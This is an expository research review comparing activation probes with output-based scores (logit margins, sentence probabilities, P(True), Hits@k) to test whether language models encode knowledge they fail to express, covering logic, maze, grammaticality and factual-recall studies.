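The final state $h$ determines $m$, and $m$ determines the answer $A$, so an ideal observer who sees $h$ can't do worse than one who sees only $A$. Qwen3-0.6B gives the same answer every time, so the second observer has to guess. A gap between the two observers is normal, because the answer reflects everything in the state only if $u$ points in the right direction and zero is a good threshold.

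The argument applies to ideal observers, and a probe trained on limited data can do worse than the answer. The argument also starts from the final state at the end of the prompt, whereas this probe uses the layer 18 state at the answer token. Later layers can add information from other tokens, so the argument doesn't imply that a probe on layer 18 must beat the margin. The probe's 0.076 advantage over the margin is an experimental result.

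The limit applies to an answer the model gives immediately. If the model first writes out its reasoning, each token becomes new input and the network runs again, so the final answer depends on hidden states that did not exist at the end of the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues allowed Qwen3-0.6B up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the extra computation made more of the information in the premises usable. The model may have worked out the answers from scratch rather than reported what the probe had detected, but it matched the probe's accuracy through its ordinary output, without any labelled examples.

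### Three diagnoses, and a maze

Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the probe with the margin whenever a model's answers are no better than guessing. The result is a clue to what has gone wrong.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would recover the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold |
| Misalignment | about 0.5 | high | access to the activations |
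| Absence | low | low | neither |

"Miscalibration" here means a misplaced threshold, which temperature scaling could not correct. Misalignment means that the hidden state separates valid from invalid conclusions, but along a direction that the output weights do not use. Of the three, misalignment is closest to what people usually mean by hidden knowledge. Absence means only that a linear probe detects little of this separation, and the model might still reach the answer through written reasoning.

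Qwen3-0.6B's problem on the logic items is mostly miscalibration, with some misalignment. Its output direction separated the two classes 75% as well as the best probe direction.

Villuri and colleagues built a maze task to test the diagnoses where a conclusion's wording could not reveal whether it was true. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the candidate conclusion states where it ends up. Every false position is the true end point of another path of the same length, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is right. As expected, a probe given only the candidate conclusion scored an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

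| Maze, Qwen3-0.6B | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| 2 to 3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |

Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the information for the longer paths. With 1,600 items, an AUC of 0.581 is probably not chance, but it is too low to be of much use. The result is reassuring about the method, because a probe with many weights did not score well on a task that the model can't do in one step.

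A misplaced threshold explains less of the gap on the shorter paths, where the ant makes only two or three moves. Under the normal model, the best threshold on the margin would be right about 56% of the time and the probe about 65%. Moving the threshold would recover roughly 6 of the 15 points between guessing and the probe, compared with 31 of 39.8 on the logic items, so most of what the probe detects on these paths is missing from the margin. The signal is weak, but this is better evidence for misalignment than anything in the logic results, and the candidate's wording can't explain it. A new threshold did more for the larger Qwen3-1.7B, raising its maze accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

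### Larger models

The probe's advantage on the logic items nearly vanished in larger models of the same family.

| Logic items | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Difference, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
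| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

For the 8B model, the interval for the difference in AUC runs from just above zero to 0.019. Forced choice gets 94.3% with the threshold at zero, so the rise in accuracy from 85% to 94% that Villuri and colleagues attribute to the fitted threshold comes entirely from reading the logits instead of the text. The text scores lower because 113 of the free-form answers contain no YES or NO, and the rest are right 93.7% of the time.

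The 4B model got 82 items wrong in free-form answers, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). But the probe, at 95.0% accuracy, got only 22 more items right overall than the model did, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 items that the model got right. As in the work by Liu and colleagues, much of the disagreement comes from two imperfect methods making different mistakes, rather than from knowledge the model fails to express.

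Training a model to please its users doesn't seem to have caused the offset. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, before any such training, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES to nearly everything, although its margin had an AUC of 0.91. The base version of the 4B model had almost no offset.

All of these results come from a September 2026 preprint that tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on synthetic tasks in English. Larger models can also give one-sided answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have extreme preferences, some for "yes" and some for "no". Accuracy alone can't show whether there is a good ranking behind those answers too.

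### When the ranking is upside down

In the remaining 30 of the 120 configurations, Villuri and colleagues used arbitrary letters as labels, with "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With the options in one order, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it was almost always larger for an invalid conclusion than for a valid one. No threshold can correct a reversed ranking, and accuracy after fitting one was about 50%. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.97, so the information is in the logits but attached to the wrong letters. None of the three diagnoses covers this case.

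Laubrock uses a similar finding to argue against threshold offsets as a general explanation. A misplaced threshold can lower accuracy, but it can't make a ranking worse than chance. Laubrock gave models negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", in 748 pairs with one true and one false statement each. The base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B both answered "False" almost every time. Their answers resembled Qwen3-0.6B's, but with the opposite word. Probes on both models ranked the statements perfectly.

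The margins, however, were much worse than Qwen3-0.6B's. Laubrock reports them as $d'$, the same distance as $d$ above, and found 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.27. Under the normal model, the best threshold would bring OLMo 2 to about 66% accuracy and would not help Apertus.

A further test suggests a reason. Laubrock trained probes on the same kind of statement without "not", and they ranked the negated statements the wrong way round, so the direction they had found probably tracks whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. The models' answers may follow that direction too, although Laubrock didn't check this item by item. Fine-tuning on example dialogues raised $d'$ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and, for Apertus, to 4.54, the highest value possible on the test.

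Two models that each give the same answer to every question can therefore have different problems, and researchers need the margin's AUC to tell which problem a model has. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested nine instruction-tuned models on 80 questions about invented worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that the story supports at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' Yes/No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Two of the models answered "Yes" to everything. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer but can't say it.

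The way Ding and Zhang asked the question clearly accounts for much of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time on a plain yes/no question about cause, but 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and its reverse, so it could express the direction when asked differently. Ding and Zhang also tried Platt scaling, but the fit collapsed into a single step, and they don't report an AUC for the Yes/No margin. Without that AUC, one can't tell whether the original answers failed because of a misplaced threshold, a reversed ranking or an uninformative margin. Anyone could calculate it from the Yes/No probabilities they have released for every item.

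## Grammar judgements: the test format decides which measure wins

Qwen2.5-7B did far better on Ding and Zhang's questions when it chose between two arrows than when it answered yes or no. A gap between probe accuracy and output accuracy can therefore depend on the format of each test as well as on whether the score comes from activations or output. Studies of factual knowledge usually change both the format and the source of the score at once.

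Grammar judgements make it easier to vary the measure and the test format separately. A language model assigns every sentence a probability without being asked a question, so researchers can score the same sentences from activations or from probabilities, and test either score on single sentences or on pairs.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one small respect, which makes one of them ungrammatical. An example is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". It comes from Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, a benchmark with 67 datasets of 1,000 pairs each. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence $s$ the higher log-probability, which is the sum over its tokens $w_n$:

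$$\log P(s) = \sum_n \log p(w_n \mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1}).$$

This test needs no threshold and no labelled examples. GPT-2 got 81.5% of the pairs right, and individual human judges agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time.

Probability is a much worse guide to grammaticality when researchers pool all the sentences than when they compare minimal pairs. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) did this with five English test sets, using GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. The AUC on the pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75, even after various corrections, although the same models got about 80% of minimal pairs right.

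Hu and colleagues explain this by treating a sentence as an attempt, with or without errors, to express a message. If a single message $m$ accounts for nearly all of a sentence's probability, their model reduces to

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m) - cD + \text{constant},$$

where $P(m)$ is how likely anyone is to express that message, $D$ is the number of grammatical errors, and $c$ is the penalty for each error. The two sentences of a minimal pair share a message, so their scores differ by about $c$. Unrelated sentences have different messages, and that difference can easily be larger than $c$. GPT-2, for instance, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

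Some linguists object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one, so a model that needs the comparison doesn't have the same knowledge. Their objection shows that raw probability is a poor measure of whether a single sentence is grammatical. But the network could still represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so researchers have looked for it in the activations.

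### The same probe on single sentences and on pairs

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,600 sentences at a time from LI-Adger, a collection of examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, and recorded the final layer's hidden state at the last token. They then subtracted the average state for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones to get a direction $\theta$. The probe's score for a new sentence with hidden state $x$ is $\theta \cdot x$.

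They then applied three measures to all 67 BLiMP datasets:

- **Thresholded probe accuracy:** the probe judges each sentence separately and calls it grammatical if $\theta \cdot x > 0$.
- **Minimal pairs scored by the probe:** the probe picks the sentence with the larger score.
- **Minimal pairs scored by probability:** the model's log-probabilities pick the sentence.

The probe's thresholded accuracy was generally lower than the accuracy of probability on pairs, but the two figures come from different test formats, so they don't show that the activations hold less about grammar than the output does. When the probe also compared pairs, its advantage over probability ranged from −13.4 to +6.89 points, depending on the model. This advantage rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the parameter count. For some larger models, the probe scored lower than probability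 when the formats differed and higher when they matched.

The normal model from earlier sections gives an idea of how much the format matters. In a later experiment by Li and Kim, successful thresholded probes on five of the strongest models averaged 66.6% on English sentences, which corresponds to $d \approx 0.86$. If the scores of the two sentences in a pair have correlation $\rho$, accuracy on pairs is

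$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0$, this equals the AUC, which is 73%. With $\rho = 0.5$, it is 80%. Changing the format could thus add 6 to 14 points without changing the probe or the activations.

The comparison on pairs is still not fully equal. The probe was trained on 1,600 labels, while the probability measure needed no labels. On the other hand, Li and Kim probed only the final layer and did not look for a better one. Larger models also have longer hidden states, which may explain some of the trend with size.

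The averages also don't show that the probe beat probability in nearly all models on some BLiMP datasets and lost in nearly all models on others. Li and Kim conclude that relying on probability alone may underestimate what a model represents. The datasets where the probe lost are evidence that relying on this probe alone would underestimate it too.

### Probes trained on scrambled sentences

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built their training data without human grammar judgements. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a newspaper corpus, and from Project Gutenberg books, and damaged each one by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They then trained a logistic probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions. They used held-out synthetic data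 to choose which layer to probe, usually one near the middle of the network.

The study tested six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and compared the probe with log-probability per token. The table shows BLiMP results for three of the models, using the midpoints of the published intervals.

| BLiMP | Pairs, probability | Pairs, probe | Mixed (AUC), probability | Mixed (AUC), probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
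| OLMo-3-7B | 79.5% | 80.5% | 0.615 | 0.715 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 84.5% | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 88% | 0.58 | 0.79 |

AUC equals accuracy on randomly matched pairs, so all four columns are on the same scale, where guessing scores 50%. For OLMo-3-7B, the probe leads by one point on minimal pairs and by ten on mixed sentences. If a researcher tested the probe on mixed sentences and probability on minimal pairs, the probe would trail by eight points, whereas swapping the formats would put it 19 points ahead.

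Testing sentences in pairs raises accuracy much more for log-probability than for the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula above implies a correlation within pairs of about 0.88 for log-probability and 0.52 for the probe's score. These estimates are rough because BLiMP mixes many constructions, but they fit Hu and colleagues' explanation that the message shared by the two sentences in a pair strongly affects both probabilities, and comparing them removes its effect.

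The probe also did better on the other English test sets. On CoLA, a collection of single sentences from linguistics publications, its AUC was about 0.75 to 0.82 across models, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for probability. On SyntaxGym, the probe reached 0.58 to 0.69, while probability was close to guessing, at about 0.52.

The test format can decide which method scores higher even when both are tested on the same sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities got 84% of Dutch minimal pairs right, and the probe, trained on English, got 77%. When the same sentences were pooled instead of paired, the probe had the higher AUC, 0.65 against 0.62. Wang and colleagues found this reversal in all four models they tested on Dutch.

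### Where the difference is largest

The size of the probe's advantage on BLiMP depends heavily on the construction. These figures are averages over the six models.

| Construction and ungrammatical example | Pairs, probability | Pairs, probe | Mixed (AUC), probability | Mixed (AUC), probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity: "The truck has ever tipped over." | 70% | 88% | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Argument structure: "Rose wasn't boasting Mark." | 70% | 83% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
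| Determiner and noun: "Rachelle had bought that chairs." | 92% | 97% | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Reflexive pronouns: "Many girls insulted herself." | 99% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Ellipsis: "Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important." | 85% | 75% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On minimal pairs, the probe's largest lead over probability is 18 points, for words such as "ever" that need a negation or a similar context. On mixed sentences, its largest lead is 0.26, for agreement between determiners and nouns. For reflexive pronouns and ellipsis, probability scores higher on minimal pairs, but the probe scores higher on mixed sentences.

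Word frequency may explain some of this. The grammatical partner of the truck sentence has "clearly" in place of "ever", and a common word can raise the probability of the ungrammatical sentence. The two ellipsis sentences use the same words in a different order, so frequency can't favour either one. But some pairs that test restrictions on question formation also differ only in word order, and comparing probabilities averages only 69% accuracy on that group, so frequency is at most part of the explanation.

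Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, offer a way to correct for frequency and length. Let $p$ be the sentence's log-probability, $u$ the log-probability based on word frequencies alone, and $\ell$ the length in tokens. Their score is

$$\frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{\ell},$$

with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fitted to human ratings. For the best models, this raised the correlation with those ratings by up to 0.33 compared with raw log-probability. Larger models needed less correction for frequency, but all of them needed some.

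Wang and colleagues corrected only for length, although their probe was trained on up to about 80,000 labelled sentences. Fitting $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the same labels would make the comparison on mixed sentences fairer. It might not close the gap, since Hu and colleagues still found poor separation with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$.

The probe seems to measure something other than probability. On BLiMP, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 to 0.31 with log-probability, and adding log-probability to its inputs did not consistently help. When all the sentences were grammatical, probability separated plausible from implausible ones better than the probe did. Li and Kim tested this more directly by fitting probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points, whereas a probe that relied on probability would have failed.

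### Labels from the test's own constructions

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap almost the same size as the one on TruthfulQA. On syntax, the probes scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked which of two sentences was better English. He, Nie and colleagues interpret the gap as one between competence and performance.

The two figures differ in labels, format and metric. The probes learned from labelled sentences in the same datasets and judged one sentence at a time. Their score is F1, adjusted for how well a probe does on random vectors. The models had no examples and had to answer "1" or "2". Comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences gave better results than asking them, so much of the difficulty came from the question format. Instruction tuning improved the models' answers about grammar but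 hardly changed the probes' scores. The same happened with Flan-T5 on word meaning.

Judging single sentences is harder than comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair, and Li and Kim's thresholded probes generally scored lower on single sentences than probability did on minimal pairs. He and colleagues' probes probably did so much better because they were trained on labelled examples of the constructions in the test. Warstadt and colleagues warned in 2019 that supervised training makes it impossible to separate what a network knows from what the classifier has learned.

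### From grammar to facts

For facts too, using the same test format for both measures can reverse which one scores higher. When a question comes with one right and one wrong answer, comparing their scores cancels anything that affects both equally, such as a general preference for YES. For example, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to two conclusions from the same premises, but its margins for them can still be compared without a threshold. Ranking many candidate answers to one question has the same advantage.

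The probe's lead on mixed sentences is weak evidence that the model has grammatical knowledge it doesn't express. Modern language models write mostly grammatical text, even though their sentence probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. Probability can have a low AUC because it also depends on things other than grammar, even if the model uses its grammatical knowledge when it writes. Factual errors are different because the model writes the wrong answer.

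The direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences is also mostly distinct from those for truth and plausibility. Li and Kim applied grammar probes to 26 datasets that cover other properties, including 11 on whether statements are true. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of cases, compared with 55.9% when they were trained on one grammar dataset and tested on another. To succeed, a probe only had to be reliably more accurate than one trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points.

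Minimal pairs are harder to build for facts. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" are both grammatical, so $D$ in the formula above is zero for both. But their messages differ, and the city names differ in frequency and perhaps in number of tokens. Comparing the two probabilities therefore mainly measures which statement people are more likely to write, as it does in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track.

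## Scoring the same candidate answers from inside and outside the model

Researchers can have the model read a proposed answer and judge whether it is correct, which is much closer to what a probe does than comparing the probabilities of two statements is. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared a probe with both kinds of output score by measuring how well each method ranked the same candidate answers to a question.

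### Knowledge as a ranking

Suppose a question has several correct answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and many incorrect ones. For a score $S$, Gekhman and colleagues define $K$ as the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs } (a,\tilde a)},$$

where $a$ is a correct answer to the question $q$ and $\tilde a$ an incorrect one. A tie counts as an error. A second measure, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

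$K$ is essentially an AUC within a single question. An ordinary AUC pools answers to many questions, so a score can have a high AUC because it is higher on easy questions. Differences between questions don't help rank the answers to one question.

In their worked example, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B.

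| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Per-token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
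| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The first two scores measure how likely the model is to write the answer, with and without a penalty for length. For P(True), the model reads the question and a proposed answer, and chooses between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. P(True) is the probability of "A" when only those two letters count.

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so its $K$ and $K^*$ are both 1.

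Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 would have hidden this difference. The probe would label all six answers incorrect and P(True) would label four of them correct, but both would be right on four of the six.

### 1,000 sampled answers per question

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection generated from the Wikidata database. Gekhman and colleagues used four of its 24 relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. This gave about 1,700 test questions for each of three models, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

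Each model generated one answer by choosing the most probable word at each step (its greedy answer) and another 1,000 by random sampling. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among these, so Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the candidates. Its accuracy was above 99%, but about 60 of every 61 answers were incorrect, so its precision is more informative. Between 91% and 100% of the answers it marked correct were correct, depending on the relation.

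Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, 500 for each relation. For each question, they used the model's greedy answer, which had to match the reference, and an incorrect answer sampled with more randomness. They required the greedy answer to be correct to try to make the probe learn which answers are correct rather than which questions the model can answer. They also kept the people, products and other entities in the training questions separate from those in the test questions, so the probe couldn't simply memorise the facts.

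The probe had a higher $K$ than the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. P(True) was the best output score every time.

| Model | Probe's relative lead in $K$ |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question | 12.5% |

The three smaller models average 40%. This figure is relative, unlike the 40 percentage points reported on TruthfulQA. For example, if P(True) had a $K$ of 0.50, a relative lead of 57% would put the probe at 0.785, which is 28.5 percentage points higher.

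### What a ranking within a question rules out

Because $K$ only compares answers to the same question, a gap in $K$ can't come from a global threshold offset like Qwen3-0.6B's or from overconfidence that temperature scaling would correct. The design also removes the mismatch in answer format, since P(True) and the probe both score a given answer.

Villuri and colleagues cite *Inside-Out* in their survey of claims about hidden knowledge, and argue that most of what such work calls hidden is already in the output logits. Their main explanation, a misplaced threshold, doesn't apply to $K$. The closest comparison in their results is AUC, where the probe beat the logit margin by about 9% in relative terms for Qwen3-0.6B and 1% for Qwen3-8B. Gekhman and colleagues found larger leads, and they tested stored facts instead of logical arguments.

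An offset could still have a minor effect if it pushes every P(True) close to 1 and the software stores probabilities at low precision, because two different scores can then round to the same number. $K$ counts such a tie as an error, as it did for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Ranking the answers by the difference between the two logits would reduce this problem.

Biases that differ between candidates matter more because they don't cancel. A model may give higher scores to familiar names, short names or names that appear in the question. P(True) could rank "BMW Group" as high as "Volvo Buses" because the first name appears much more often in the training data. A method with labelled examples can learn to correct for these biases, as Tjuatja and colleagues corrected sentence probabilities for word frequency.

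### What the probe could learn from its labels

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 4,000 labelled answers to 2,000 questions, which covered the same four relations as the test, and chose its layer using a development set of nearly 200 more questions. P(True) had only a short instruction, and none of the three output scores used worked examples or fine-tuning. The researchers also tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked much worse than P(True).

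Keeping the entities separate prevents the probe from learning who married whom, but it can still learn what a correct answer usually looks like. Every correct training answer was a greedy answer that matched the Wikidata entry, and every incorrect one was sampled at high randomness, where odd wordings are more common. In the test, the reference answer is again in Wikidata's form, while the other candidates are random samples. The prompt for Llama and Mistral also allowed the reply "None", which can never be correct here. A probe could learn to score such answers lower without using any stored fact.

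I doubt that the form of the answers explains everything, because many of the wrong answers the model sampled are ordinary names such as "BMW". But the main comparison includes no text-only classifier, so it's hard to say how much form explains. Training one on the same 4,000 answers would help. A simpler check would be to add a wrong name from Wikidata to each list of candidates and see whether the probe ranks it above the wrong names the model sampled.

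The same labels might also improve the output's ranking, as in most of Laubrock's tests on chat messages, or let the output outperform the probe, as in the geometry audit by Liang and colleagues. Gekhman and colleagues found that the probe did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, so an equal-label comparison would not need a large dataset. Researchers could use the 4,000 answers to fine-tune the model's "A" or "B" verdict, or to train a small classifier that combines the three output scores with answer length.

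The size of the gap also seems to depend on how well each model handles the verification prompt. Gekhman and colleagues attribute Llama's small gap to its good P(True) scores, since its probe leads the other two output scores by much more. Gemma, which has the largest gap, doesn't accept a separate system prompt, so they joined the two parts of the P(True) prompt into one. Joining the parts hadn't worked well enough when Gemma was answering questions, and they wrote a new prompt for that task. Some of Gemma's 57% gap may therefore reflect the wording of the P(True) prompt.

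### The best possible output score

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a higher average $K$ than every external score. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use hidden states. They tested one internal score and three external ones, and they call their results a lower bound because a better internal score might exist.

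But a better external score might exist too. Let $K_{\text{int}}$ and $K_{\text{ext}}$ be the best values that any internal and any external score could reach. The measured gap is then

$$K_{\text{probe}} - K_{\text{P(True)}} = (K_{\text{int}} - K_{\text{ext}}) - (K_{\text{int}} - K_{\text{probe}}) + (K_{\text{ext}} - K_{\text{P(True)}}).$$

The last two brackets are each at least zero. Using a single probe can make the measured gap too small, and testing only three output scores can make it too large. Nobody has measured either error, so the measured gap isn't a lower bound on hidden knowledge as the paper defines it. For example, if the probe has a $K$ of 0.80 and P(True) has 0.65, the measured gap is 15 points. If the best internal score would reach 0.85 and the best external score 0.82, the true gap is 3 points.

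One good probe is enough to show that some internal score reaches a given $K$. Showing that no external score can reach it requires an argument that covers every external score, because a finite set of tests cannot rule them all out.

Taken literally, the definition also allows output scores that most people would call internal. In a standard model, the difference between any two tokens' log-probabilities is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, as is the margin of YES over NO. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 tokens and a final hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so the full list of probabilities is normally more than enough to recover that state. A linear probe on the final hidden state could then be rewritten as a score based only on token probabilities. The difference between inside and outside would disappear for that layer but remain for earlier ones.

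The definition is more useful if it limits which external scores count, as Xu and colleagues do by specifying which predictors an observer may use. For instance, it could allow any prompt and any method that uses at most 4,000 labelled answers. This probe ranked answers better than three simple output scores that use no labels.

### Correct answers that the model never sampled

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. A model that answered a question correctly just 0.3% of the time would have a 95% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 1,000 samples, so the models were very unlikely to answer these questions correctly. Yet Gekhman and colleagues report that for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it.

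They also give a stricter figure of 7.2%, which counts only questions where none of the samples was correct, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and $K^*$ was 1. The probability condition should exclude almost no questions, because 1,000 samples would miss an answer with a 1% probability only about once in 23,000 attempts. The 9% may instead include questions like the one about the Volvo B58, where the model sampled "Volvo" but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses".

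On the stricter count, the probe scored the reference answer above every other candidate in about 13% of the questions with no correct sample (7.2 out of 56). Guessing would rarely do this with dozens of candidates. But the form of the answer could also help the probe most on these questions, because the reference is the only candidate the model didn't generate.

This result compares a probe that reads the answer with a model that has to write it, so much of the difference may reflect the gap between recognising an answer and producing one. P(True) also reads the answer, so the share of never-sampled answers that it ranks first would show how many can be recognised without access to the activations.

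### From better rankings to better answers

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose the final answer from the 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
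| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Same, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing with the probe raises average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing the most probable sample gives 22.3% without the probe, so the probe accounts for only 1.4 points of the gain. The table doesn't include P(True), the best output score by $K$, so the probe's advantage over the strongest output method could be even smaller.

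Adding the reference answer by hand whenever the model didn't sample it raises accuracy to 32.0%. This method is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but the result shows that the probe would often pick the right answer if the model proposed it.

A large lead in $K$ doesn't mean a large gain in accuracy. Gemma has the largest lead, at 57%, and the smallest gain, at one point. Llama has the smallest lead of the three and gains 3.3 points. The lead in $K$ is measured against P(True), so it can be large because P(True) does badly rather than because the probe does well. Choosing an answer also depends on which candidate ranks first, whereas $K$ averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect candidates. With one correct and 100 incorrect candidates, a $K$ of 0.95 means that an average of five incorrect answers rank above the correct one.

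The models produced at least one correct answer for 44.3% of the questions (last row of the table), but their greedy answer was correct for only 21.2%. The additional correct answers are in the output itself, though some may be lucky guesses. The probe picks a correct sample for only a little over half of the questions that have one.

### Correct answers lower in the output distribution

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) introduces Hits@k, a measure used to look for unselected answers without sampling or training anything. Hits@k is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the $k$ tokens with the highest logits. For example, when asked for the capital of Washington state, a model may write "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high score.

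On questions about well-known entities from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B had a Hits@k of 48.3% with $k=5$ and 90.5% with $k=100$. (The paper's text gives 57.9% for $k=5$, which is higher than any DBpedia figure in its tables.) Tao and colleagues conclude that the model has far more factual knowledge than its answers express.

These percentages are probably much too high. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "the" would match "Netherlands". With 100 tokens, accidental matches must be common, and Tao and colleagues don't report how often the tokens match a randomly chosen wrong answer. Even with $k=1$, they report a Hits@k of 17.2%, while the model's greedy answers were right at most 9.8% of the time.

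A real match can also be a guess. If a model gives high scores to five cities in Washington, the capital will often be among them even if the model can't distinguish it from the others. $K$ is stricter in this respect because the correct answer has to score higher than the wrong ones.

A further experiment by Tao and colleagues is more convincing because it grades complete answers. They prompted models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and more than half of Llama-3-8B's DBpedia responses were "unsure" or otherwise uninformative. They then excluded such tokens, took the most probable remaining token and let the model continue. On the well-known DBpedia entities, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B and from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral-7B. So some models give uninformative responses to questions they would answer correctly if forced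 to answer. Forcing an answer presumably also produces more false ones, and Tao and colleagues offer the method only as a way to analyse models.

### Reaching hidden answers by reasoning

Written reasoning also helps a model produce answers that it would otherwise rarely sample. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models that can answer with or without reasoning. The questions came from four EntityQuestions relations, chosen by the same criteria, and from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of harder factual questions. They measured the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Reasoning raised this share for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

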